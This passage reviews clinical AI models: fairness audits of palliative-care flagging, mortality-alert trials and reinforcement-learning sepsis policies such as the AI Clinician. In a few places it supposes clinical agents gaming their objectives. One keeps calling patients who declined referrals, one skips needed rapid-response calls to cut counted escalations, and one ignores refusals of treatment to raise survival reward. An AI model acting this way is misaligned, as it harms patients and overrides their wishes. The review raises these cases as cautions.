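Mayo Clinic's label, past palliative care consultations, carries a similar risk. Death is a safer label in this respect, but a model that predicts it still uses inputs that depend on access to care. Stanford's newer hospital model uses age, sex, and the tests and procedures that doctors ordered in the past year. A sick person who rarely sees a doctor has few orders and may look healthy, as Penn patients without recent blood tests did during the pandemic.

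Developers also have to fill gaps in patient records. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024) describe a cancer model at Mount Sinai in New York for which they replaced each missing value with the median for all patients. This makes an untested patient look average. They note that poor access to care leaves patients from minority groups with less complete data. If such patients are sicker than their records suggest, a palliative program that uses the model will underestimate their risk and offer them fewer conversations.

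A program that selects patients by predicted death also misses people who are in pain but likely to live for years. If untreated pain is more common in one racial group, the program will miss more people in that group. Comparing predicted and actual deaths by race would not reveal the problem.

### Fairness audits of palliative models

Ganta and colleagues tested the Mount Sinai model, which predicts death within 180 days, on 43,274 patients. They used three measures of fairness:

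- **Equal opportunity:** the model flags the same share of the patients who die in each group.
- **Equalized odds:** it also flags the same share of the patients who survive.
- **Disparate impact:** the measure compares the overall share of patients flagged in each group.

The team decided in advance that a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 would count as no racial bias. All comparisons met this standard, but it is loose. A model that flagged 72% of dying patients in one group and 58% in another would also meet it.

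The figures for Black and White patients show why the choice of measure matters.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Flagged, among those who died | 72% | 70% |
| Flagged, among those who survived | 32% | 28% |
| Died, among those flagged | 28% | 21% |

A flag was more likely to be correct for a Black patient, yet Black patients who survived were also more likely to have been flagged by mistake. This can happen because a higher proportion of Black patients died. When death rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can make the last three rows of the table all equal, so a hospital has to decide which error matters most. Ganta and colleagues prioritized equal opportunity, reasoning that an unneeded conversation does little harm, while a missed patient may go without important care at the end of life. They also warned that if mistaken flags were consistently more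 common in one group, clinicians might start ignoring flags for that group.

The audit left out Native American patients because there were fewer than 50 of them. Stanford's audit, reported in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), had too few patients in many more groups. It compared predictions with doctors' answers when asked if they would be surprised if a patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care, because waiting to see who died would have taken too long. If doctors underestimated the risk in one group, a model that made the same mistake would look fair.

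Neither Stanford's model nor the Epic index performed differently by sex. The clearest warning about ethnicity came from the Epic index on the cancer ward. It flagged 28 of the 105 cases in which doctors would not have been surprised by the patient's death, but only 2 of 22 among Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "other", and none of 13 among the men in that group. On the general medicine service, Stanford's model flagged neither of the two such men.

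The published 95% intervals for both of these zero results run from 0 to 0, as if there were no uncertainty. The researchers used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed patients. Because the model flagged none of them, every new sample also gives zero. A standard exact method gives an upper limit of about 25% for 0 of 13 and 84% for 0 of 2. With only two men, the second result is almost no evidence about the model. The result for the 13 is worth following up, although the team tested many subgroups and counted some patients more than once.

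Small groups are hard to audit even when a hospital makes a serious effort. Stanford's audits averaged 115 hours of work per setting across three settings and lasted eight to ten months. Hospitals could pool several years of data or combine results with other hospitals. Until they do, a finding of "no significant difference" in a small group often means that there was too little data to detect one.

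### Evidence that automatic flagging can narrow gaps

Ganta and colleagues point out that clinicians may assume patients from minority groups do not want to talk about serious illness. An automatic flag or referral could make the offer of a conversation depend less on such assumptions.

In Penn's first trial of reminders to cancer doctors, the share of visits with a recorded conversation rose from 0.9% to 5.2% for Medicaid patients and from 1.3% to 4.4% for all patients, according to Manz and colleagues. An interaction test, which checks whether the reminders had a different effect on Medicaid patients, gave P = .03. The published ratio suggests that the increase in odds was about twice as large for Medicaid patients as for others (95% interval, 1.1 to 4.4 times).

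The researchers made similar comparisons by age, race and ethnicity, sex and type of clinic, and found no other clear differences. Even if the effect were the same for everybody, five independent tests would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one P value of .03 or lower. The finding is encouraging but needs repeating, and it does not show that the predictions, rather than the rest of the package, narrowed the gap.

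At Tennessee Oncology, where referrals went ahead unless a doctor objected, the difference was larger but rested on fewer patients.

| Completed a palliative care visit | Usual care | Default referral |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White patients | 9.4% | 41.3% |
| All other patients | 3.9% | 53.0% |

The default more than closed the gap, but the interaction test gave P = .06. The 3.9% visit rate represents about two patients, so one more visit would have raised it to nearly 6%. Parikh and colleagues estimated that the default multiplied the odds of a visit by 32 in the second group, with an interval from 7 to 155. That group also includes patients with no recorded race or ethnicity. The default clearly increased visits in this group, but the trial cannot reliably show that it helped them more than White patients.

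Penn's second trial found no evidence that the effect of its added messages differed by race. Takvorian and colleagues enrolled 770 Black patients but only 122 Hispanic patients, too few to test for a difference by ethnicity. Across the three trials, there is no sign that flagging patients widened gaps in conversations or visits, and there is some evidence that it narrowed them.

Clinicians who override a default could reopen a gap between groups that the default had closed. One Tennessee clinician stopped a referral because the patient did not speak English. A hospital would miss this if it compared only the predictions by group, so it would also have to compare how often each group received an offer.

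### The same error with opposite effects

Suppose that every patient in two groups of 100 has a 9% risk of death, but a score predicts 9% for the first group and 12% for the second. At Penn's threshold of 10%, clinicians would receive reminders about everyone in the second group and nobody in the first. In a shortage with only 100 ventilators, the first group would get all of them.

| Error in the predicted risk | Offers of palliative care | Access to a scarce ventilator |
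|---|---|---|
| Too high | More | Less |
| Too low | Fewer | More |

Correcting the error would also have opposite effects on ventilator triage and palliative referral. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of a model that predicts intensive care deaths, found a calibration gap of 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and flagged the group for recalibration before anyone used the model. If recalibration lowers a group's predicted risks, its members move up the ventilator queue, but fewer of them pass a fixed threshold for palliative referral. The hospital might then have to lower that threshold to keep offering palliative care conversations to the same people.

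If a clinical agent used one risk score for several tasks, any error in the score would affect all of them. An audit of the score for one task would not show whether it was fair for another. Lu and colleagues surveyed ten staff members, one of whom doubted that a model is fair or unfair in itself and thought "the way the model is used could be fair or unfair."

### Whether more referrals are a gain

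This comparison treats an offer of palliative care as a benefit, which some patients would dispute. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* describes significant distrust of the medical system in many historically marginalized communities. Someone who has had trouble getting treatment may hear an offer of palliative care as a suggestion to give up. If a program sends these offers to more Black patients because it overestimates their risk, those patients may have good reason to object.

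Some patients also want more treatment. The patient survey in Penn's second trial suggested that this is common, but the published results do not break down the answers by race. In Miller's data, 5.6% of stays by Black patients involved a do-not-resuscitate order or another limit on treatment, compared with 9.7% of stays by White patients. The difference may reflect different wishes, or doctors may have talked with Black patients less often about their wishes.

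The main reply is that patients can decline an offer. Some did in Tennessee, but 53% of patients outside the non-Hispanic White group completed what they were offered, so distrust did not keep most of them away. Patients have no comparable choice when a triage score ranks them too low for a ventilator.

This reply is fairly convincing for a phone call that a patient can end. It is weaker if declining leads to more calls, or if the hospital measures success by how much treatment patients give up. An agent trained to increase accepted referrals could learn to keep calling people who had already said no, and many of those calls would probably go to the patients who trusted the hospital least.

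## Rescue alerts: the same risk score used to treat more

Hospitals also use predictions of death or decline to call for more treatment. In a randomized trial in Taiwan, doctors warned about high-risk patients gave them more intensive care, and fewer of those patients died. In eleven New Jersey hospitals, software notified an emergency team directly. A patient with a high score might therefore be offered palliative care at one hospital and an intensive care bed at another, and no one could tell from the score alone which was right.

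### The electrocardiogram trial

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine learning model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. The trial enrolled 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in emergency departments and hospital wards, and randomized each patient separately. Doctors could see the model's report for patients in the alert group, and they got a text message within minutes if the risk was high. High risk meant a score above the 95th percentile in a broader population. The trial's patients were sicker than that population, so about 9% of them passed the threshold.

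The team's conference abstract, *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*, gives the size of each group.

| Died within 90 days | Alerts | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3.6% of 8,001 | 4.3% of 7,964 |
| Patients with a high-risk ECG | 16.0% of 709 | 23.0% of 688 |

Across all patients, the death rate was 17% lower with the alerts, but the 95% interval ran from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small. Nearly all of the difference was among patients with a high-risk ECG, as one would expect if the alerts caused it. The same doctors treated both groups, so if the alerts made them more watchful with everybody, the trial would have underestimated the benefit.

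Doctors gave the flagged patients more intensive care, more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms, and more heart ultrasounds and blood tests. In *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023), Chin Lin, who led the study, said the team did not know what doctors should do after an alert, so it asked them to take the warning seriously and decide for themselves. Lin thought the alerts helped most when patients had less obvious signs of illness, because doctors would have given visibly critical patients intensive care anyway.

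It is still unclear how the alerts saved lives. Among flagged patients, deaths from heart problems fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but all deaths fell by 7 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from other causes of death. In the control group, a high-risk ECG also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the study, suggested to Merschel that patients may have done better because doctors spent more time with them and ran more tests. If so, the alerts still helped by directing doctors' attention to these patients, but a simpler way of choosing patients might have worked too.

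More treatment also cost more. In *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* (2025), Hsieh, Lin and colleagues put the average medical cost at $6,204 with the alerts and $5,803 without them, which works out to about $59,500 for each death averted. The interval around that estimate was very wide, from a small saving to $385,950. Penn's program also warned doctors about patients who were likely to die, but its reminders prompted them to consider a conversation, and spending was lower in the group whose doctors received them.

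If Penn had used the Taiwanese model, its doctors would have received that request for the same 709 patients. About 50 of those patients survived the 90 days but would probably have died under usual care. They might have welcomed a conversation about their wishes, but it would have been a poor substitute for the treatment.

### Later trials

No later trial has repeated this one. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, included no other randomized trial whose main result was a mortality benefit. The model's developers have licensed it to a computer manufacturer, and many of the researchers could profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. An independent trial would therefore be especially useful.

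Another randomized trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a different ECG model, designed to detect hearts that pump weakly. Death rates did not clearly differ (4.3% with the model and 4.5% without it). Doctors also did not order more heart ultrasounds, the usual way to confirm the diagnosis (17.1% with the model and 17.3% without it). This result is compatible with the first trial's and suggests that an ECG warning has little effect if doctors don't change what they do.

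A warning system that uses nurses' documentation instead of ECGs provides more encouraging evidence. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research, describes a trial that randomized 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The summary also notes that earlier warning systems, which relied on measurements such as vital signs and blood tests, had mixed results.

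### New Jersey's automatic calls to an emergency team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, used the Epic Deterioration Index, which is a different product from Epic's index of death within a year. According to the medical magazine The Hospitalist, the Deterioration Index is a regression model that predicts whether a patient will die, have a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care or need a rapid response team, which goes to patients on ordinary wards who are suddenly getting worse. Staff decide whether to move a patient to intensive care or call the team, so the index partly predicts what the hospital will do.

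*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes a program that calculates a score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the patient's record. When the score passes 60, the program sends a notification to the phones of the rapid response team on duty. It sends none if the patient is already in intensive care or receiving comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

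In the journal *NEJM AI*, Thomas Nahass and colleagues evaluated the program by comparing patients before and after it began. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) summarizes the results for 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals.

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response team called | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Died in the hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. With that reduction in odds, a death rate of 23.1% would fall to about 19.8%, which is 14% fewer deaths, although Pennic presents the result as an 18% cut in mortality.

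### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

This was not a randomized trial, so other changes may have contributed to the fall in deaths. The network also introduced a sepsis alert and began reviewing patient deaths to learn from them, according to *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a note from the nursing leadership group AONL. It was still moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system when it began validating the index in 2023, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review.

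The extra team calls are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. They reached about 12 more of every 100 high-risk patients, while the adjusted death rate fell by about 3 per 100. To cause that fall alone, the calls would have had to save more than one in four of the additional patients. Some calls that would have happened anyway may also have saved lives by coming earlier. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm," and the researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness and the alerts.

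The program may also have changed which patients counted as high-risk. After their training, nurses may have checked vital signs more often and recorded brief abnormalities they would previously have missed, which would have pushed healthier patients' scores above 60. Risk adjustment only partly corrects for this. Hospital deaths can also fall without anyone living longer if more patients leave for hospice and die elsewhere.

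*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied another automated model linked to rapid response teams. It counted deaths within 30 days of an alert, which avoided much of the hospice problem. Patients in the intervention group were 16% less likely to die than those in the comparison group (95% interval 10% to 22%). This study was not randomized either.

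Stanford researchers tested the Epic Deterioration Index with a stronger design. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it. These groups are much alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. Among 9,938 patients, the alert and the joint response by nurses and doctors lowered the risk of an escalation by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate applies mainly to patients near the threshold and may not hold for those with much higher scores.

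The Stanford team defined an escalation as a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. It therefore counted rapid response calls as bad outcomes, whereas RWJBarnabas reported an increase in them as a sign that its program was working. Each choice makes sense in context, because Stanford's ward staff were supposed to act early enough to make the call unnecessary, while at RWJBarnabas the call was the intervention. But a clinical agent built to reduce escalations as Stanford defined them could improve its results by not calling the rapid response team for a patient who needed it.

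### Why the automatic first step matters

In the Taiwanese trial, nothing further happened unless the patient's doctor responded to the message. The New Jersey program contacts a second group of clinicians whether or not the patient's doctor has noticed a problem, which protects a patient whose own doctor is busy or too optimistic. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the network chose to alert the rapid response team rather than the bedside nurse or the attending physician.

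Automatic notification also removes the chance to object beforehand. With Tennessee Oncology's default referrals, doctors had 48 hours to opt out, but a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing cannot wait that long. In New Jersey, the safeguard comes after the notification, when the team decides whether the patient needs anything. Even with automatic notifications, hospitals recorded a team call for only 37.5% of high-risk patients. The rules that block some notifications may explain part of the gap, and in other cases the team may have decided that a visit was unnecessary. A mistaken notification takes some of the team's time and perhaps delays a visit to somebody who needs it more.

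The exception for comfort care lets an earlier human decision override the score. It works only if someone has asked the patient and recorded the answer. A patient who would refuse intensive care but was never asked will still get a visit from the team. The exception also has to be narrow, because blocking alerts for everyone with a do-not-resuscitate order would deny some patients treatment they had never refused, such as antibiotics for pneumonia.

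### Risk of death and benefit from treatment

The benefit of a treatment is the difference that it makes to a patient's risk of death:

benefit = risk of death without the treatment − risk of death with it.

Two patients can have the same high risk of death even though doctors can reverse the cause in one and no treatment works for the other. An ordinary mortality prediction model gives only the risk, so it cannot identify which patient has more to gain from treatment.

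The same patient could trigger both kinds of alert. Duke sent its doctors alerts about advance care planning and also developed a rescue alert. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, the rescue system updates a patient's risk of deterioration every 20 minutes and pages staff if the risk passes a threshold.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman whose lung cancer has spread is on a hospital ward. One evening she develops a fever, her blood pressure drops and she becomes confused. One model sends a rescue alert to the rapid response team. A second model gives her a 45% risk of dying within 30 days, and her doctor receives a message recommending a conversation about her wishes. Both the rescue alert and the 30-day estimate may be accurate.

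The team first needs to find out whether the danger is reversible. She might have an infection from an intravenous line, which doctors can treat by removing the line and giving antibiotics. Or she might have pneumonia behind a tumor that is blocking her airway and no longer responds to treatment. Suppose half of similar past patients went to intensive care and half did not, with the following risks of death.

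| Cause | Without intensive care | With intensive care | Average risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected line | 65% | 25% | 45% | 40 points |
| Pneumonia behind the tumor | 47% | 43% | 45% | 4 points |

If her record that evening looked the same in both cases, the model would give the same 45% risk, even though intensive care would make ten times as much difference if she had an infected line. To know how much it would help her, the team would have to examine her, look for the source of infection and find out how her cancer had responded to treatment. It would also need evidence about what intensive care achieves for patients like her. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) developed separate models to recommend treatments for such patients.

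Even with a good estimate of benefit, the decision would depend on what she wants. With an infected line, she might accept a few days in intensive care to raise her chance of survival by 40 percentage points. If she had always said she didn't want to be on a ventilator, her doctors could still give antibiotics and fluids on the ward. With the blocked airway, most people might decline intensive care for a gain of 4 points, but she might accept it if her daughter was flying in the next day.

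Because she is confused, she may be unable to explain any of this, so the team would have to ask her family or find a note from an earlier conversation. If neither was available, starting treatment and reviewing it the next day would usually be safer, because doctors can stop treatment later but cannot undo a death. If she had not wanted a ventilator, though, starting treatment would still be a distressing mistake.

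The two alerts can be used together. *Early detection of critical illness outside the intensive care unit* (Granich, Sutton and colleagues, 2016) found that research on early warning systems gave little guidance on respecting patients' preferences. Their pilot in two hospitals linked an automated warning system to a supportive care team, so that staff could clarify what a patient wanted as well as respond to the emergency. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Guidelines on Recognizing and Responding to Clinical Deterioration Outside the ICU* suggest that clinicians who respond to such emergencies should know how to ask about a patient's goals, but rate the evidence for this as low in certainty. The guidelines make no recommendation on whether responders should include staff trained in palliative care.

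If separate clinical agents acted on the woman's two alerts, one might reserve an intensive care bed while the other arranged a hospice visit. To resolve the conflict, the agents would need to know why she was declining and what she wanted. A more accurate estimate of her risk of death would not provide that information, and somebody would have to be responsible for getting it before either agent went ahead.

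## Learning sepsis treatment from survival

Rescue alerts leave the choice of treatment to clinicians, but some researchers have used past patients' records to work out which treatment is most likely to keep a patient alive. The best-known result is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis every four hours. Its developers rewarded it for survival and penalized it for death, so its objective was the outcome that other programs predict. They meant it to advise doctors, but a clinical agent could use the same method to choose doses itself.

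### How the AI Clinician learned

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). Too much of either can do harm, and practice varies widely. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In this kind of machine learning, a program looks for the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns the most reward over time.

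Programs often learn this way by trial and error, which would be dangerous for patients. The team instead used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, keeping a fifth of them for testing:

1. It divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and blood tests.
2. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups, or states. Patients in the same state looked alike in the data.
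3. The team defined five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, with "none" as the lowest level of each. Together they gave 25 possible actions.
4. It counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action. It left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose among treatments doctors actually used.
5. It gave a reward of +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, and −100 if not. The other steps earned nothing.
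6. It then calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected total reward.

The total reward for one patient is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T,

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, T is the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The team chose 0.99. A survivor with a 14-step record therefore earns 0.99¹³ × 100, or about 88. A death after 14 steps costs 88 and a death after four steps costs 97, so the policy scores slightly better if a dying patient takes longer to die. With a lower discount factor this difference would be larger.

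The learned policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors more often. In records from 128 other US intensive care units, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30%.

### Estimating the result without treating anyone

No patient had been treated by the policy, so the team estimated its value from patients whose doctors happened to do what it would have done. The method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient a weight. At every step, it multiplies the weight by

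probability that the policy chooses this dose / probability that doctors chose it.

Suppose doctors gave patients in a certain state one of two doses equally often, and the policy recommends the first. The team let the policy choose its recommended dose 99% of the time and one of the other 24 options the remaining 1%. The weight of a patient who received the first dose is then multiplied by 0.99 / 0.5, or about 2. If the 1% is spread evenly, the weight of a patient who received the second dose is multiplied by about 0.0008, so a patient has almost no influence on the estimate after one mismatch.

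On a scale from −100 to +100, the estimated value in the other hospitals was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the learned policy. For 14-step records, about the average length in the Boston data, the discounted value is roughly 0.88 × (100 − 200 × death rate). The doctors' value then corresponds to a death rate of about 18%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in the hospital, and the policy's value to about 2%. Even without discounting, the policy's value would correspond to a death rate of only 8%. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor are very unlikely to prevent most sepsis deaths, so the policy's estimated value was probably much too high.

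One reason is that few patients match a policy for long. If doctors agreed with it at 70% of steps, and each step were independent, fewer than 1% of 14-step records would match throughout. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar sepsis policy, also with 750 states, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them counted toward the estimate. Those patients were hardly typical, since they stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Several of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

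The AI Clinician study also reported that patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones were the least likely to die. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern with a policy that chose doses at random and another that never gave treatment. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so for almost any policy that usually recommends small doses, patients whose doses are far from the recommended ones will die more often.

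### Hidden reasons and odd advice

Past treatment can distort what a program learns, as it did in the pneumonia and blood pressure models. If doctors give larger doses to patients who look worse than their records suggest, the larger doses will seem harmful. Testing at other hospitals may not reveal this error, because doctors there probably do the same.

Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With so few untreated patients for comparison, doing nothing could look better than a treatment with known bad results. In another experiment, the program could decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilators noticeably more often than doctors did. The excess disappeared once it could also choose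 fluids and vasopressors, because it had been recommending ventilators for any patient who needed more care.

The recommendations also depended on how the program grouped patients. When the researchers sorted patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point, the resulting policies agreed with the original about 26% of the time, so a patient's recommended dose could depend mostly on an arbitrary technical choice. The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions and selected the one with the best cautious estimate of its value. Testing it on records from other hospitals guarded against choosing a version that scored well by chance, but not against errors that both sets of records shared.

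Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that, strangely, giving no one fluids or vasopressors had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment in most of the original study's 500 versions. They thought the evaluation favored healthier patients and did not score the policy on hard cases, where it disagreed with the doctors.

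The developers responded in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-treatment estimate came only from the healthiest patients, but denied that their policy's score had the same explanation, because the policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the policy was not simply leaving patients alone, but the patients who matched it may still have been atypical. The small number of matches in the similar experiment gives reason to suspect that they were.

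Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the program, which recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This example is weaker evidence. Komorowski and colleagues replied that it came from a different model, trained on far fewer patients, and that the patient's real doctors had also done little for more than ten hours, so the case was probably unusual.

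The developers also defended the AI Clinician by arguing that it chose among treatments doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had. They agreed that the program was far from ready to dose patients by itself and needed prospective testing.

The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted it to include short-term goals such as a safe blood pressure, because a program rewarded only for survival might never learn to use vasopressors to raise blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output can still reduce long-term survival, and that survival is what matters to patients. The risk to long-term survival is a good argument against rewarding short-term measures alone. Survival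 is what matters to many patients with sepsis, but not to all of them.

### The 2025 vasopressin study

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower decision of when to start vasopressin. Patients with septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may add vasopressin as a second drug. The team trained a program on 3,608 patients in California to decide every hour whether to start vasopressin, then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

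The program's reward combined death in the hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, which often rises in the blood during shock. This gave the program feedback every hour. But vasopressin raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, so starting it could earn some reward even if it did not improve survival.

| In the 227 hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
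|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When doctors' hourly decisions matched the rule, the odds of death in the hospital were 19% lower (95% interval 9% to 27%). However, the result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the reduction was 9% and no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for every part of the reward. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends making sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis, because the weights reflect judgments about what matters.

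The study was retrospective, although a later review, *Transforming sepsis management*, calls it prospective. According to *OVISS*, a review of the study on the critical care website The Bottom Line, earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, which might do better by timing the drug for each patient. But the rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so it is not very selective, and the earlier results are still a reason for caution. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

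### Tests with doctors

There still seems to be no randomized evidence that a learned sepsis policy saves lives. Zhao describes healthcare reinforcement learning as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence." The AI Clinician's developers planned to work toward a trial in stages. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the first study would compare the program's advice with doctors' actual decisions in two English hospital trusts, without showing the advice to the doctors on duty. The next would run the program at the bedside in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a target of 64 participants, including both doctors and patients, and describes the study as preparation for a large randomized trial. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but a 2026 registry copy, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists its status as unknown and its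 last update as February 2023.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that randomized doctors instead of patients. The researchers first evaluated another sepsis model on 6,928 past patients. Overall, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the decisions of the patients' own doctors. This advantage disappeared when several organ systems were abnormal or when the reasonable treatments differed widely, situations in which a doctor might most want advice.

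The team then gave 228 critical care doctors written descriptions of complex cases. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments in advance.

| | Best-rated treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| Doctors without advice | 47.1% |
| Doctors shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Always following that recommendation | 31.8% |

The improvement over doctors without advice was not statistically significant (P = .077), and agreement with a panel does not show whether a patient would survive. The difference between the last two rows is more informative for clinical agents. When the recommendation was poor, doctors often changed it to a similar but better treatment. An agent that carried out the same recommendations without changing them would have chosen a best-rated treatment in fewer than a third of these cases.

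However, doctors moved toward the exact recommendation about as much when it was poor as when it was good. Showing them a list of treatments to avoid was no safer. With that list, they chose a best-rated treatment 42.9% of the time and sometimes avoided a good option because the list included it.

### Deaths that are not failures

A reward for survival ignores what the patient wanted. The AI Clinician's reward would treat these four imaginary patients as follows.

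| Patient | Reward | From the patient's point of view |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers and goes home | +100 | A success |
| Dies because treatment came too late | −100 | A preventable death |
| Refuses further treatment and dies in comfort | −100 | The care she asked for |
| Is alive at 90 days on a ventilator he had said he would never accept | +100 | The outcome he wanted to avoid |

Replacing the third patient's death with the fourth patient's survival would raise the score by 200 points, as much as preventing the second patient's death. An agent with this objective would have no reason to accept a refusal, because every refusal that shortens a life lowers its score.

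Komorowski and colleagues excluded some patients from the 2018 study because their doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. The records did not state this directly, so the team excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. This kept the program from learning from doses that were not chosen to prolong life.

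The rule could not find everyone with limits on treatment. If a woman refused vasopressors from the start, the rule would have left her death in the data as a failure, because she never received any. It would have done the same with a man who stopped them and died two days later. It might also have removed someone whose blood pressure had recovered but who then died suddenly. And clinicians could not apply the rule at the bedside, because it depends on when the patient died.

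The later hospital studies used a better method. Both the bedside study and the earlier study in which doctors did not see the advice (ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*) excluded patients who were not for full active care, such as those "not for vasopressors". Clinicians know about such limits when they decide on treatment. But a patient who agrees to full treatment on Monday may refuse further treatment on Wednesday, so an agent would have to check for changes throughout the stay.

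Kalimouttou and colleagues do not mention excluding patients with treatment limits in the text of their 2025 article. If these patients were included, they could have made vasopressin look better than it was. Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival and the learned rule recommends it for 1,000 patients, of whom 800 want full treatment and 200 have limits.

| | Received vasopressin | Did not receive it |
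|---|---|---|
| Full treatment (35% die) | 400 patients, 140 deaths | 400 patients, 140 deaths |
| Limits on treatment (80% die) | 20 patients, 16 deaths | 180 patients, 144 deaths |
| Total | 420 patients, 37% die | 580 patients, 49% die |

The drug seems to prevent deaths only because patients with treatment limits rarely receive it and often die. Adjusting for how sick patients are would remove some of this difference, but two equally sick patients can want different care. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46 to explain their result. The links in this example are much stronger, though in real data the adjustment would already account for part of the effect.

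The AI Clinician's lead developer has since questioned whether every sepsis death is a failure. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), he and his coauthors argue that sepsis can be the natural end of life for people who are frail or have advanced disease. They warn that labeling all these deaths as failures pushes models toward more aggressive treatment. They suggest that AI could also help find patients whose decline is probably irreversible, so that doctors talk with them about their goals sooner.

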